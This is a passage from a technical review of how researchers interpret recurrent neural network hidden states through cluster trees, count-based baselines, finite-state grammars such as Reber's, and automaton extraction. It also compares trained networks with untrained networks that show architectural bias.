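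| Average for "eat" | Resulting tree | Matching corpus statistic |
|---|---|---|
| State after "eat" | Nouns and verbs poorly separated | Probability of each next word |
| State just before "eat" | Nouns and verbs separate, noun classes clear, verb classes less so | Probability of each preceding word |
| Change caused by "eat" | About as good as the state just before | Change in the next-word probabilities |

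The cleaner trees are not better evidence of learning, because Plate's warning about averages applies to them even more strongly. They are based on the state just before each word, which the word itself has not yet affected. In Elman's grammar, "woman" and "man" appear at random in the same positions, so their averages would be almost identical even before training.

The third tree doesn't add independent support either. It uses the average change caused by a word, which is the average state after the word minus the average state just before it, and those are the other two measures. The tree's orderly grouping probably comes partly from the states just before each word.

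### The tree without a network

For the main comparison, Chater and Conkey calculated how likely each word was to follow each of the 29 words in the training sentences, then clustered the 29 words by these probabilities. They judged the resulting tree very similar to the network's current-word tree but gave no figure for the resemblance. They said the other two measures also matched their statistical counterparts, but printed only the first count-based tree. They concluded that the network was "successfully sampling the relevant statistic".

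A miniature language with five words can show how a tree like this arises. Its sentences are "woman eat cookie", "woman sleep", "man eat cookie" and "man sleep", and they run together without breaks. The following table gives invented counts of the next word, assuming each of the five words occurs 100 times. It leaves out "eat" because "cookie" always follows it.

| Current word | eat next | sleep next | woman next | man next |
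|---|---|---|---|---|
| woman | 53 | 47 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| cookie | 0 | 0 | 52 | 48 |
| sleep | 0 | 0 | 48 | 52 |

Dividing each row by 100 gives the probabilities. "Woman" and "man" differ by 0.06 in two columns, so the distance between them is √(0.06² + 0.06²), or about 0.08. "Cookie" and "sleep" are about 0.06 apart. "Woman" and "man" are each 1.00 from both "cookie" and "sleep". Under any of the usual linkages, "cookie" and "sleep" merge first, then "woman" and "man", and the two pairs join last, at a height of 1.00.

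The tree correctly groups the two words for people, although the counts contain no information about meaning or grammar. But it also groups the noun "cookie" with the verb "sleep", because both end sentences and the next sentence begins the same way after either. Counts of the preceding word would separate them by a distance of 1.2, because "cookie" always follows "eat" and "sleep" always follows a word for a person.

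Elman's own templates have the same property. The three food words, the two breakable objects and the verbs "think", "exist" and "sleep" occur only at the ends of sentences. The program chose each new sentence independently of the last, so all eight words have the same next-word probabilities, and their next-word counts differ only by chance. No linkage method could reliably use those counts to separate the nouns from the verbs. This probably explains much of the poor separation that Chater and Conkey found.

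They attributed the poor result to the structure of the data, not to the network. This is correct for next-word probabilities, but Elman used much the same sentences and the same averaging, and his tree kept "sleep" among the verbs. His tree therefore can't come from next-word counts alone. The rest most likely comes from the preceding words, which reach the hidden layer through the context units. A fair baseline for his tree would have to count neighbouring words on both sides.

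### What the network adds to the counts

Thornton found the count-based tree worrying because the philosopher Andy Clark had suggested that a fully interpreted cluster analysis was the closest thing a network had to a linguist's theory of what speakers know. If the network only samples a statistic, the fact that it is a network can't explain the categories.

But Thornton also described a more favourable view, in which the counts can serve as a theory of what the network computes, but not how. No one programmed Elman's network to keep a table of word pairs, but its hidden states came to reflect one. On this view, the network's achievement is recovering the statistics in a form it can use to make predictions, and the match with the counts explains why it works.

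Part of the match follows from good prediction. The network computes its outputs from the hidden state, so two words must have different hidden states if the network makes different predictions after them. But the output weights can also map different hidden states to the same prediction, as they seem to have done for "cookie" and "sleep" in Elman's network.

A table of next-word counts for 29 words has 841 cells, while Chater and Conkey's network had about 31,000 connection weights, so the network was not a compact summary of the counts either.

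Memory is more likely to be what the network added. A table of word pairs gives the same prediction after every "eat", although the right prediction in Elman's grammar depends on the subject. But other tests by Chater and Conkey show that Elman's training method gives the network only a limited memory. They trained networks to repeat a random stream of zeros and ones after a delay, and compared Elman's method with back-propagation through time, which sends the error back through several earlier steps. With a delay of one step, a network with two hidden units trained by back-propagation through time reached a squared error of 0.001 after three passes, while Elman's method still had an error of about 0.1 with four hidden units. With a delay of two steps, most networks trained by Elman's method had errors little or no lower than 0.25, the error from always answering 0.5.

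Chater and Conkey explained that Elman's method can retain older information if that information also helps with the predictions in between, which is often the case in sentences but never in a random stream. They nevertheless predicted that training through time would produce much the same clusters on Elman's grammar, because his simpler method had already learned the statistics that the clusters reflect.

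The network might also generalise beyond its training sentences. Elman's later network predicted "boy" as an object although the word had never appeared as an object in its training data. A raw table of counts gives such a combination a probability of zero, but a researcher can first group the words in the table and then count pairs of groups, which also extends the uses of one word to similar words. Thornton's interpretation of the tree itself is the stronger one. The case for the network has to rest on how it handles context and new combinations of words, which a tree of type averages doesn't test.

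### Clustering 40 million words of newsgroup text

Finch and Chater (1992), in *Bootstrapping Syntactic Categories*, tested how well counts could identify word categories in real English. Learning grammar poses a puzzle because its rules are stated in terms of categories such as noun and verb, but those categories seem to be justified only by the rules that use them. They proposed finding the categories first, using simple statistics that assume nothing about the rules.

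They collected 40 million words from internet newsgroups and analysed the 1,000 most common ones. For each word, they counted how often each of the 150 most common words occurred in each of the two positions before it and the two positions after it, which gave a list of 600 counts. They compared the lists by Spearman's rank correlation, which uses the order of the counts rather than their sizes, so a common word and a rarer one could still match if they occurred in similar surroundings.

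The tree had branches for verbs, prepositions, subject pronouns, numbers, countries and many other categories. Smaller branches often joined words of similar meaning, such as "thus" and "therefore". Finch and Chater reported that fewer than 5% of the words were in the wrong branch, but they named each branch after the category of most of its words and left out words without a clear category, such as "edu". The branches were fairly pure by this measure. Nouns and adjectives each occurred in more than one part of the tree, but splitting a category this way didn't count as an error.

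They then replaced each word with the label of its group and clustered short sequences of labels. "The women" and "most data" became the same pair of labels. If one group had 20 words and the other 600, one pair of labels would cover 12,000 pairs of words, many of which might never occur in the text. The clusters resembled noun phrases, verb phrases and prepositional phrases.

Finch and Chater also implemented their method as a network. Its first layer strengthened the connection between a word and each of its neighbours whenever they occurred together, a rule known as Hebbian learning. A second layer sorted the resulting patterns into a fixed number of groups. This network was close to a table of co-occurrence counts, so whether to call the method a "network" or "statistics" is partly a matter of description.

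A small version of the network, given letters instead of words and only two groups to sort them into, separated the vowels from the consonants exactly. On a transcript of 12,000 phonemes, the separation was approximate. The network had learned which letters occur near each other but nothing about how they sound. This supports the suspicion that the letters on either side of the middle one in NETtalk's window could have produced much of its vowel–consonant split.

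The weakness of this method is that it gives each word only one row of counts, so it cannot separate a word's noun and verb uses. One of the network's groups contained "update", "trade" and "attack", which are all used as both. Alexander Clark (2000), in *Inducing Syntactic Categories by Context Distribution Clustering*, observed that earlier techniques gave good results but did poorly on ambiguous and rare words, and proposed an algorithm that could be extended to handle both.

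### Networks trained on speech to children

Finch and Chater doubted that Elman's approach would work with a realistic grammar and vocabulary, and expected learning to be extremely slow if it happened at all. Huebner and Willits (2018), in *Structured Semantic Knowledge Can Emerge Automatically from Predicting Word Sequences*, showed that this was too pessimistic. They trained simple recurrent networks with 512 hidden units on about 5 million words of transcribed speech to children under three. The networks used a local code for 4,096 words and learned by back-propagation through time. Before training, predicting the next word was about as hard for them as picking from 4,102 equally likely words. After training, it was about as hard as picking from 44, measured on transcripts not used in training.

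Huebner and Willits also applied principal component analysis to the hidden states. The first component explained about 18% of the variance and mainly separated nouns from other words. The second explained 13% and had verbs at one end and interjections and sound words at the other. The third contrasted words for eating with words for playing, singing and reading. All three fit the statistics of the transcripts. The third, for example, fits because meals and play involve different words and rarely occur together.

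The hidden states of individual tokens could distinguish different uses of the same word, which a single row of counts can't. The 175 occurrences of "helicopter" had similar hidden states, whereas those of "june" fell into clearly different groups because it is both a month and a name. A count table could separate the month from the name only if a researcher first sorted the occurrences by context.

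For comparison, Huebner and Willits trained Skip-gram, a network that learns a list of numbers for each word by predicting its neighbours, without information about how far away they are. Skip-gram performed about as well as an LSTM, a more elaborate recurrent network with gated memory, but it grouped words more by shared situations than by kind. For example, it might place "dog" closer to "leash" than to "cat". Word order therefore seems to matter for grouping words by kind, which fits Finch and Chater's decision to count each neighbouring position separately. But Skip-gram is itself a trained network, so it is only an indirect substitute for a tree built from raw counts.

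Wang, Vong and colleagues (2023) modelled their analysis in *Finding Structure in One Child's Linguistic Experience* on Elman's, using speech that one child heard between the ages of 6 and 25 months. They also tested n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short sequences. These models provide a baseline for prediction but have no hidden states to cluster.

In *A systematic investigation of learnability from single child linguistic input*, Qin, Wang and Lake (2024) extended the work to six network architectures and speech from three children, with 212,000 to 240,000 training words per child. They clustered the word embeddings that the networks learned from scratch instead of hidden states averaged over contexts. This avoids Plate's objection. Nouns and verbs formed two large clusters in every network, and body parts, clothing and animals formed smaller ones. The similar clusters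 across such different architectures suggest that the categories come mainly from the speech.

Qin and colleagues also tested whether the networks could use context to classify a missing word as a noun or a verb, as in "we are going to __ here". An LSTM trained on the first child's speech got 98% right. Always guessing "verb" would have got 65%, but a table of the words found beside nouns and verbs would be a more demanding comparison.

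Clusters can look convincing even when the finer similarities between words are poor. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained networks on speech recorded in 20 families and compared the networks' word similarities with people's judgments. For the family with the most speech, about 726,000 tokens, the correlations were only 0.04 to 0.07. Pooling the speech of all 20 families, 2.8 million tokens, raised the correlation to 0.15 for a small GPT-2 model. Qin and colleagues used a much easier test, drawing their trees of meaning from the six most frequent words in each of eight chosen categories.

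Changing the training text is a more direct way to find out which statistics a network uses. *The Structural Sources of Verb Meaning Revisited* (2025) compares models trained on ordinary sentences with models trained on sentences whose word order was shuffled or whose words were replaced. Replacing words did more damage to noun learning, and shuffling did more damage to verb learning. Co-occurrence counts that ignore word order may therefore be a reasonable baseline for nouns but a poor one for verbs. Elman's sentences had a similar problem, since "sleep" and "cookie" can be told apart only by counting the words on the correct side.

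Researchers still average hidden states in much the way Elman did. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) takes 68 early words from six categories, including animals, food and clothing, and represents each word by its average hidden state over up to 30 excerpts from transcripts of children's conversations. Plate's warning applies to these averages too. Counting the neighbouring words in the same excerpts and clustering the counts would show how much of the grouping is already in the text.

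## Networks trained on a known finite-state grammar

Researchers had no independent list of the states that Elman's network should have found, so they could judge its cluster tree only by whether it looked sensible or resembled the corpus statistics. But when a small artificial grammar generates all the training data, researchers know which situations a perfect predictor must distinguish, so they can mark each branch of a cluster tree right or wrong.

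In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained simple recurrent networks on data from a known finite-state grammar. They had described parts of the work earlier in a conference paper, *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, and a technical report, *Encoding Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (1989).

### Reber's grammar

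A finite-state grammar is a set of nodes joined by one-way arcs, each labelled with a letter. A string is legal if its letters match, in order, the labels on a path from the start node to the end node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber had designed for experiments on human learning.

| Node | Ways to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 (start) | T to node 1, or P to node 2 |
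| 1 | S back to node 1, or X to node 3 |
| 2 | T back to node 2, or V to node 4 |
| 3 | X to node 2, or S to node 5 |
| 4 | P to node 3, or V to node 5 |
| 5 | End of the string |

The shortest strings are TXS and PVV, and the two loops allow strings of any length. Each letter labels two arcs, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what can follow. In a string that begins TXX, for example, S or X can follow the first X, but only T or V can follow the second.

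Nodes 1 and 3 are the most informative pair. Both allow S or X next, so next-letter counts of the kind Chater and Conkey clustered can't distinguish them. A perfect predictor must still distinguish them, because an X leads from node 1 to node 3 but from node 3 to node 2.

### A network with three hidden units

The first network had three hidden units. The input and output were local codes for the five letters, plus markers for the beginning and end of a string. The training program chose between the two arcs at each node with equal probability, and the network learned to predict the next letter. The journal article reports training on 60,000 strings. The technical report gives 200,000, and describes one run that had reached the same standard after 60,000.

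As in Elman's task, the best output for each letter is the probability that it comes next, which is 0.5 when two letters can follow. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues derive this from the expected squared error of an output unit with activity a, whose target is 1 with probability p. The error is p(1 − a)² + (1 − p)a², which is lowest when a = p. In practice, the activities for legal letters sometimes fell as low as 0.3, so the researchers counted a letter as predicted if its unit's activity was above 0.3.

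By this standard, the network accepted all of 20,000 legal strings. It also classified 130,000 random strings correctly, accepting the 260 that happened to be legal and rejecting the rest. Random strings are a fairly easy test because four of the six possible first symbols are illegal, so two-thirds of the strings fail at the first symbol. Only one in 27, or about 4,800 strings, is still legal after three symbols and tests the network on later ones. The network also predicted both legal successors, and no other letters, at every step of several legal strings more than 100 letters long.

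The hidden states show how it distinguished the two X's. These are the published activities for the beginning of the string TXXVV:

| Letters so far | Node | Hidden state | Main predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.01, 0.00, 0.10 | T 0.53, P 0.38 |
| T | 1 | 0.84, 0.00, 0.28 | X 0.56, S 0.39 |
| TX | 3 | 0.74, 0.00, 0.93 | S 0.44, X 0.37 |
| TXX | 2 | 0.06, 0.09, 0.99 | V 0.55, T 0.50 |

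The hidden states after the first and second X are 0.69 apart. Those for nodes 1 and 3 are almost as far apart, at 0.66, although the network makes similar predictions from both. The network has therefore learned a distinction that matters only for later predictions.

### When the groups matched the nodes

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded the hidden state after each letter in a small random set of legal strings and clustered the states by Euclidean distance. The groups in the resulting tree matched the nodes of the grammar. Each state came from a single token, so averaging can't have produced the match.

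The match is also good evidence of learning, because the input code alone would tend to group strings by their last letter. In the three-unit network, strings that had just ended in V shared a branch with strings that had just ended in S, because both letters can lead to node 5, so training must have overcome the difference between their input codes. In Elman's token tree, by contrast, every occurrence of a word stayed in that word's own branch, as would tend to happen with the local code alone.

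Within each node's group, the hidden states divided further by the path that led to the node. In the group for node 5, strings ending in VV, PS and XS formed separate subgroups. A cluster tree always subdivides its groups somehow, but these subgroups did not have to follow the paths in such an orderly way.

T, TS and TSS all lead to node 1, so an ideal finite-state machine would be in the same state after each of them. The network's hidden state was slightly different for each. These differences don't help the network perform the task. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed them to the recurrent architecture, having seen traces of the path in the network before any training.

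### Fifteen hidden units

Groups and nodes did not usually match this closely. With 15 hidden units, only nodes 4 and 5 had a single group each. The activations for nodes 1, 2 and 3 split into groups according to the arc that led to the node. Node 1, for example, had one group for arrivals by T and another for arrivals by S.

Even this overstates the match, because node 4 has only one incoming arc and so could not have split in this way. Of the four nodes with more than one incoming arc, only node 5, where the string ends, had a single group. The tree had nine groups for five nodes.

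The larger network performed just as well, and it reached the standard after only 20,000 strings. Compared with the grammar, its cluster tree would appear to divide three of the five nodes wrongly, even though the network made no mistakes. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explained that with only three hidden units, back-propagation has to discard information about the path. With more units, several hidden states can represent the same node.

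Too few hidden units can cause errors. Networks with three hidden units, when trained from some starting weights, gave nodes 1 and 3 almost the same hidden state and could not tell the first X from the second. A cluster tree that merges two nodes is therefore a more serious warning sign than one that splits a node, at least if the merged nodes require different predictions later.

### Trees before, during and after training

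To see the order in which a network learns, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained one with 15 hidden units on 12 strings from a reduced version of the grammar, which starts at node 1. They drew a tree before training and after 100 and 700 passes through the strings.

Before training, each letter had its own group, subdivided by the preceding letters. The distances were small, with a scale that went up to only 0.6, because the starting weights were small.

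After 100 passes, the groups still followed the letters, but letters with similar successors had moved together. T and V, which can both come before V, were in one group, and P and S, which can both come before X or S, were in another. The subdivisions by path had almost disappeared. In the published activities for two S's, one at the start of a string and one at the end, context had little effect. The context units' activations were about 0.2 apart, but the resulting hidden states were only 0.03 apart. The network made nearly the same predictions after both, although only the second S can end a string.

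Servan-Schreiber and colleagues explained this by the order in which the signals become reliable. Early in training, the hidden state for each letter keeps changing as the input weights change. The context units hold a copy of that changing state, so adjustments to the context weights tend to cancel out. Once each letter has a stable hidden state, the context units indicate the previous letter consistently, and the network can begin to use that information.

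By 700 passes, it had done so. The final S was now grouped with the final V because both come before the end of the string, and the overall distances had more than doubled. Only later did the network learn predictions that depend on letters further back.

These trees make the final structure much easier to interpret. The grouping by letter was there from the start, so it isn't evidence of learning, but the grouping of different letters with the same successors developed during training. The path information was present before training, almost vanished, and then returned in a form the network could use.

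Servan-Schreiber and colleagues checked the order of learning without clustering, using a network trained on all 43 legal strings of up to eight letters. Every 50 passes, they compared its average outputs with the probability of each letter given the previous one, two, or up to six letters. Probabilities based on a single previous letter fit the outputs best after 50 and 100 passes, and those based on progressively longer sequences fit best later. The boundaries between stages are unclear because each comparison used only 11 averages and the probabilities for different lengths were correlated. But the outputs support the general order suggested by the cluster trees, from single letters to longer contexts.

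### Graded states and earlier letters

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues called networks like these "graded state machines". In an ordinary finite-state machine, two routes to the same node end in exactly the same state, so the state doesn't show which route was taken. In a graded state machine, the hidden states for the two routes are close enough for the network to treat them alike in most respects, but they can still differ slightly.

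That difference is useful when a prediction depends on earlier letters. They trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 short strings. After TSSXXV, either P or V can follow, and the network's outputs for them were 0.54 and 0.48. TSSSXXV has one more S near the beginning, so there is room for only one more letter, which must be V. The network's output rose to 0.97 for V and fell to 0.02 for P. It also did fairly well on the 22 strings it had not been trained on. In 165 predictions, it wrongly predicted a letter in 10 cases and missed one of two possible letters in another 10.

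The correct states are more complicated in this task because each depends on both the node and the number of letters so far. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues described the tree as grouping hidden states by prediction, by current letter and by path. They could have used one of these three principles to explain almost any branch after seeing it, so this tree is weaker evidence than the one from the three-unit network.

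Training can also erase the traces of earlier letters. If the only strings are PSSSP and TSSST, the first letter matters only for predicting the last. At every earlier step, the correct prediction is the same for both strings, so back-propagation tends to make their hidden states more alike. A network with 15 hidden units learned the task, but only after about 10,000 passes through the two strings.

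In a larger experiment, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues placed a version of Reber's grammar between a first and last letter that were either both T or both P. When the middle section had the same probabilities after either first letter, the network correctly predicted the last letter in 75% of test strings. It was wrong in 6.3% and favored neither letter clearly in the rest. They then trained a network on strings in which the first letter slightly changed the probabilities in the middle. This network predicted every last letter correctly, even on test strings where the middle gave no clue. Because the first letter had slightly affected the earlier predictions during training, the network had learned to keep it in its hidden state.

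In the cluster tree, hidden states from the same position in the middle section were neighbours even when the strings had begun with different letters. Only the lowest forks separated them by first letter, so cutting the tree higher up and treating each large group as one state would discard the information needed to predict the last letter.

In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen made a more general objection to turning such clusters into finite-state machines. In automata theory, two states are the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs. Two hidden states can be close together without meeting this condition. Kolen gave an example of a network with three recurrent units in which 1,000 points, all starting within 0.01 of a central point, spread throughout the network's range within 50 steps, so no grouping by distance could treat them as one state for long.

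His example proves that this can happen, but not that it happens in networks trained on simple grammars. The three-unit network succeeded on strings of more than 100 letters, which suggests that its states were stable. But Zeng, Goodman and Smyth found in *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* that the clusters in some other trained networks became unstable on longer strings.

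### Automata from a school reader

In *Knowledge Extraction and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1998), Schellhammer, Diederich and colleagues applied the idea to natural text. They took 106 short sentences from a primary-school reader and replaced each word with its category, such as noun, verb or article. With a marker between sentences, this gave a sequence of 643 items from ten categories. They trained simple recurrent networks to predict the next item in the sequence.

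A network with two hidden units predicted 51% of the items correctly. Its hidden states could be plotted directly, and they grouped by current category, with subgroups based on the preceding categories. Schellhammer and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had learned to represent sequences at least three items long. The inference is doubtful because Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found such subgroups in untrained networks.

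A network with nine hidden units got 69% right. To find its states, the researchers used k-means clustering, which requires choosing the number of groups, k, in advance. It starts with k centres, assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing.

They treated each group as one state of an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state as it reads its input. For each state and input category, they counted how often each group came next and kept only the most common transition. They chose the automaton's predictions in the same way, then tested it on the training text.

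| Number of states (k) | Transitions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 34 | 43% |
| 8 | 39 | 54% |
| 10 | 45 | 53% |
| 12 | 53 | 57% |
| 14 | 54 | 56% |
| 16 | 59 | 59% |
| 18 | 62 | 60% |
| 20 | 67 | 60% |
| 22 | 68 | 59% |

Always guessing "noun" would have scored about 30%. The automaton with eight states was easy to read, and three of its states followed nouns at different average positions in the sentence. But a table that predicts each category from the previous two scored 62% with only 42 rules, better than any of the automata. The network scored seven points higher than the table, but Schellhammer and colleagues lost that advantage when they reduced the network's hidden states to 22 groups or fewer.

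Like Elman's scores, all of these come from the training text.

### Choosing the number of clusters

The automaton has eight states because Schellhammer and colleagues set k to 8. The scores give no reason to prefer a particular number, since they rise unevenly and level off at around 60%. Deciding where to cut a cluster tree amounts to the same choice.

Keeping only the most common transition can hide a poor grouping of hidden states. If a group contains hidden states for two different nodes, the same input will sometimes lead from that group to different groups. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes the majority count as a standard way to resolve such conflicts. The resulting automaton is deterministic, with one next state for each state and input, regardless of how often the network made other transitions. Reporting the share of transitions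 discarded would show how much the automaton leaves out.

When the grammar is known, researchers can measure the effect of k. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, used seven simple grammars for strings of zeros and ones, whose correct automata have three to six states. They followed Schellhammer's method of counting transitions, but their networks had a different recurrent architecture. If k is smaller than the true number of states, the method can't recover the correct automaton. If k is larger, a standard minimisation procedure can merge the extra states. They also found that the starting hidden state made very little difference to the extracted automata, which answers one of Kolen's worries for these grammars.

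Minimisation merges two states if they behave identically on every future input sequence, however far apart their hidden-unit activations are. In the network with 15 hidden units trained on Reber's grammar, it would merge the two groups for node 1, since S and X lead to the same nodes from both. It would keep nodes 1 and 3 separate because the letters that can follow an X differ between them. The nine groups would become the grammar's five nodes.

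Choosing a larger k than necessary is therefore sensible for small grammars. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) used k = 20 for grammars that need at most seven states, and the results were not very sensitive to the exact value. This approach is less reliable when an important difference is small, as with the first letter of the strings with a middle section. The extra clusters may then capture larger differences that don't affect the output, and minimisation can't recover a distinction the clustering has lost.

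Another approach uses the known states as labels, so there is no need to choose k. *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* (2023) describes such tests on networks trained on 59 artificial languages. Classifiers learned to identify the correct automaton state from the hidden state, which measured whether the states were separable without relying on a clustering algorithm. Together with clustering tests, the results supported the idea that hidden states cluster by automaton state in most of the cases examined. However, training the classifiers requires known states, and the school reader has none.

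## Cluster structure in untrained recurrent networks

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues clustered the hidden states of an untrained network as well as those of the trained network whose tree matched the nodes of Reber's grammar. The untrained network's tree was also orderly, grouping the states first by the current letter and then by the letters before it. Recurrent networks with small weights tend to sort their inputs this way, and a network with a single hidden unit is enough to show why.

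### A network with one hidden unit

Suppose the unit's activity is h(t) = x(t) + 0.3 h(t−1), where the input x(t) is either 0 or 1. The unit applies no S-shaped function, and the weight of 0.3 is arbitrary and never changes.

If the activity starts at 0, it can never rise above 1/(1 − 0.3), or 1.43, which it approaches when the input stays at 1. The previous state, multiplied by 0.3, therefore adds between 0 and 0.43 to the current input. The new state lies between 0 and 0.43 after an input of 0 and between 1 and 1.43 after an input of 1, so no state falls between 0.43 and 1.

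Each band splits again according to the second-to-last input. If the last two inputs were both 0, the state lies between 0 and 0.13, and if they were 1 and then 0, it lies between 0.30 and 0.43. The upper band splits in the same way. Each earlier input splits the bands again, with gaps 0.3 times as wide as those from the split before.

These are the states after all eight sequences of three inputs, starting from an activity of 0:

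| Inputs, oldest first | State |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.00 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.39 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.00 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1.09 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1.30 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |

Single, complete and average linkage give the same groups. All three first join the sequences that differ only in their oldest input, then those with the same last input, and finally the two bands. The gaps between groups are real and not an artifact of the clustering method. The tree correctly describes the states, but its structure does not come from learning.

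The last input separates the states cleanly only if the recurrent weight is small enough. With a weight of 0.6, the state would lie between 0 and 1.5 after a 0 and between 1 and 2.5 after a 1, so the two ranges would overlap.

The same example illustrates Kolen's objection that a finite-state machine extracted from a network can depend on how the researcher divides up the network's states. Dividing them at 0.7 gives a two-state machine that remembers the last input, while dividing them at 0.2, 0.7 and 1.2 gives a four-state machine that remembers the last two. A researcher can keep doubling the number of states in the machine this way without changing the network.

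### Kolen's network with random weights

Kolen wanted to show that the clusters Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had found could arise without training. He built a simple recurrent network with two hidden units, drew its weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and left them untrained. He then ran every legal string of up to eight letters from Reber's grammar through the network and clustered the hidden states.

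The states grouped by the last letter and then by the letter before it, as in the one-unit example. Kolen explained this with the theory of iterated function systems, which describes the result of repeatedly applying functions from a fixed set, in any order. Each letter corresponds to one function, which takes the previous hidden state and gives the next. If every function brings points closer together, strings that end in the same few letters must lead to nearby states, however the strings began.

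The strength of this effect can be calculated from his published weights. The four recurrent weights were about −0.44, −0.43, 0.76 and 0.49, which can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most 1.09. The S-shaped function then reduces that distance to at most a quarter, so when two states receive the same letter, the distance between them falls to at most 27% of what it was. The states lie in a square with a diagonal of 1.41, so two states with the same last letter can be at most 0.39 apart. The limit is 0.11 if they share the last two letters and 0.03 if they share the last three.

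This limit applies only to states that share letters. Random input weights usually keep different letters apart, although the limit doesn't require it. Kolen got similar results from a second-order network, in which each letter has its own set of recurrent weights, and he argued that the explanation extends to other recurrent networks with a fixed set of inputs. He thought cluster analysis might still be justified for feed-forward networks such as NETtalk, although random hidden layers in these networks also tend to preserve the similarities between inputs.

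Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about training recurrent networks was a property of the network "independent of its training". In Reber's grammar, the last two letters (counting the start of the string as a letter) always determine the current node, so a network that separates pairs of letters also separates the nodes.

This conclusion goes too far, because a network can separate the nodes without grouping each node's states together. Strings ending in VV, PS and XS all lead to node 5, but in Kolen's tree those ending in VV were on the branch for V and the others were on the branch for S. A string can reach node 2 by a P, a T or an X, so that node's states were spread over three branches. But the trained network with three hidden units had grouped all of each node's states together regardless of the current letter, which Kolen's explanation doesn't predict.

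His criticism applies much better to the trained network with 15 hidden units. Eight of its nine groups each contained only states that had followed a single letter, and even an untrained network tends to separate states that follow different letters. The ninth group, for node 5, combined states that had followed S and V, so it is the clearest sign of learning in that tree.

Kolen also took Servan-Schreiber and colleagues to believe that the clusters were a product of training. But they had written that context units tend to encode the path even without error correction, and that larger starting weights would strengthen this tendency. The two sides disagree mainly about how much training adds.

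Kolen suggested that training might mostly change how the output units use the hidden states. A sufficiently complicated output function could give the right answer for each cluster, however the clusters were arranged. But the output units in these networks compute a weighted sum and apply an S-shaped function. In the one-unit example, suppose an output unit has to be on when the last two inputs were the same and off when they were different. From the lowest band of states to the highest, it would need to be on, off, off and on. It can't do this, because its activity can only rise or only fall as the state increases. Kolen accepted that the network therefore has to arrange its clusters so that a single layer of output units can make the predictions. Comparing cluster trees from before and after training can reveal this rearrangement.

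### Predictions from an untrained hidden layer

An untrained network's states might form an orderly cluster tree and still be useless for the task. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková tested this in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2004) by measuring how well the untrained states predict the next symbol.

They first proved a general version of the limit on distances. Suppose each new symbol reduces the distance between any two hidden states to at most C times what it was, with C less than 1. In a network with N hidden units, any two states are at most √N apart, since each activity lies between 0 and 1. If two sequences end in the same r symbols, their final states are therefore at most C^r × √N apart.

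Their main networks had 16 hidden units and starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5. Such weights have a standard deviation of 0.29, and a random 16 × 16 matrix of them typically stretches distances by a factor of at most about 2.3. The S-shaped function reduces this factor, giving a C of roughly 0.58. Two sequences with the same last ten symbols would then lead to states no more than about 0.02 apart.

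Tiňo and colleagues used k-means to sort the hidden states into up to 300 groups, and counted which symbols followed each group in the training sequence. To predict a test sequence, they ran it through the network and looked up the counts for each hidden state's group. They called this a neural prediction machine, which keeps the network's hidden layer but replaces the output weights with a table of counts.

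For comparison, they used a variable-length Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few and looks further back only when that changes the prediction. They ran every model on two datasets. The first was a sequence of 10,000 changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, sorted into four symbols by size and direction. The models trained on the first 8,000 and predicted the last 2,000. The second was an artificial language in which every 1 needs a matching 3 and every 2 a matching 4, nested like brackets, as in 1243.

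Tiňo and colleagues scored each model by the average negative logarithm, to base 4, of the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. A perfect prediction scores 0, and treating all four symbols as equally likely scores 1. Their results for networks are averages over ten runs. The percentages in brackets convert each score to a typical probability for the correct symbol.

| Model | Laser | Nested language |
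|---|---|---|
| Variable-length Markov model | 0.20 (76%) | 0.62 (42%) |
| Untrained hidden layer with counts | 0.17 (79%) | 0.68 (39%) |
| Trained network | 0.14 (82%) | 0.52 (49%) |
| Best possible | not known | 0.477 (52%) |

Training the network barely improved its performance on the laser data. The untrained hidden layer already did better than the Markov model, so a researcher who saw only the trained network's good score and tidy clusters would greatly overestimate how much it had learned.

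Predicting the nested language required information about more than recent symbols. After the first 3 or 4 symbols in a string, the first half fully determines the rest, but an untrained network's traces of the first half fade with every step. Training closed about four-fifths of the gap between the untrained layer and the best possible score. The trained networks' states predicted well with as few as 20 clusters, whereas the untrained states benefited much more from a large number of clusters. Training seems to have made the broad divisions between hidden states, which appear at the top of a cluster tree, useful for prediction.

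The untrained layer's scores slightly overstate what it can do without learning, because the counts came from the training data and only the arrangement of the states was unlearned. A table for 300 groups can also use arrangements that a layer of ordinary output units can't. The comparison is still a good one for cluster analysis, which studies the arrangement and ignores the output weights. Tiňo and colleagues recommended always comparing a trained network with both an untrained one and a Markov model.

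*Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance* (Christiansen and Chater, 1999) compared hidden states before and after training on several artificial languages with recursive structure. These structures included centre-embedding, as in "the mouse the cat chased ran", where the verbs come in the reverse order of their nouns, and cross-dependency, where they come in the same order. Christiansen and Chater used discriminant analysis, which looks for the directions in a space that best separate groups the researcher has defined in advance. This avoids having to interpret a cluster tree, and the untrained network provides a baseline for how much separation to expect. They found some useful organisation before training and called this tendency architectural bias.

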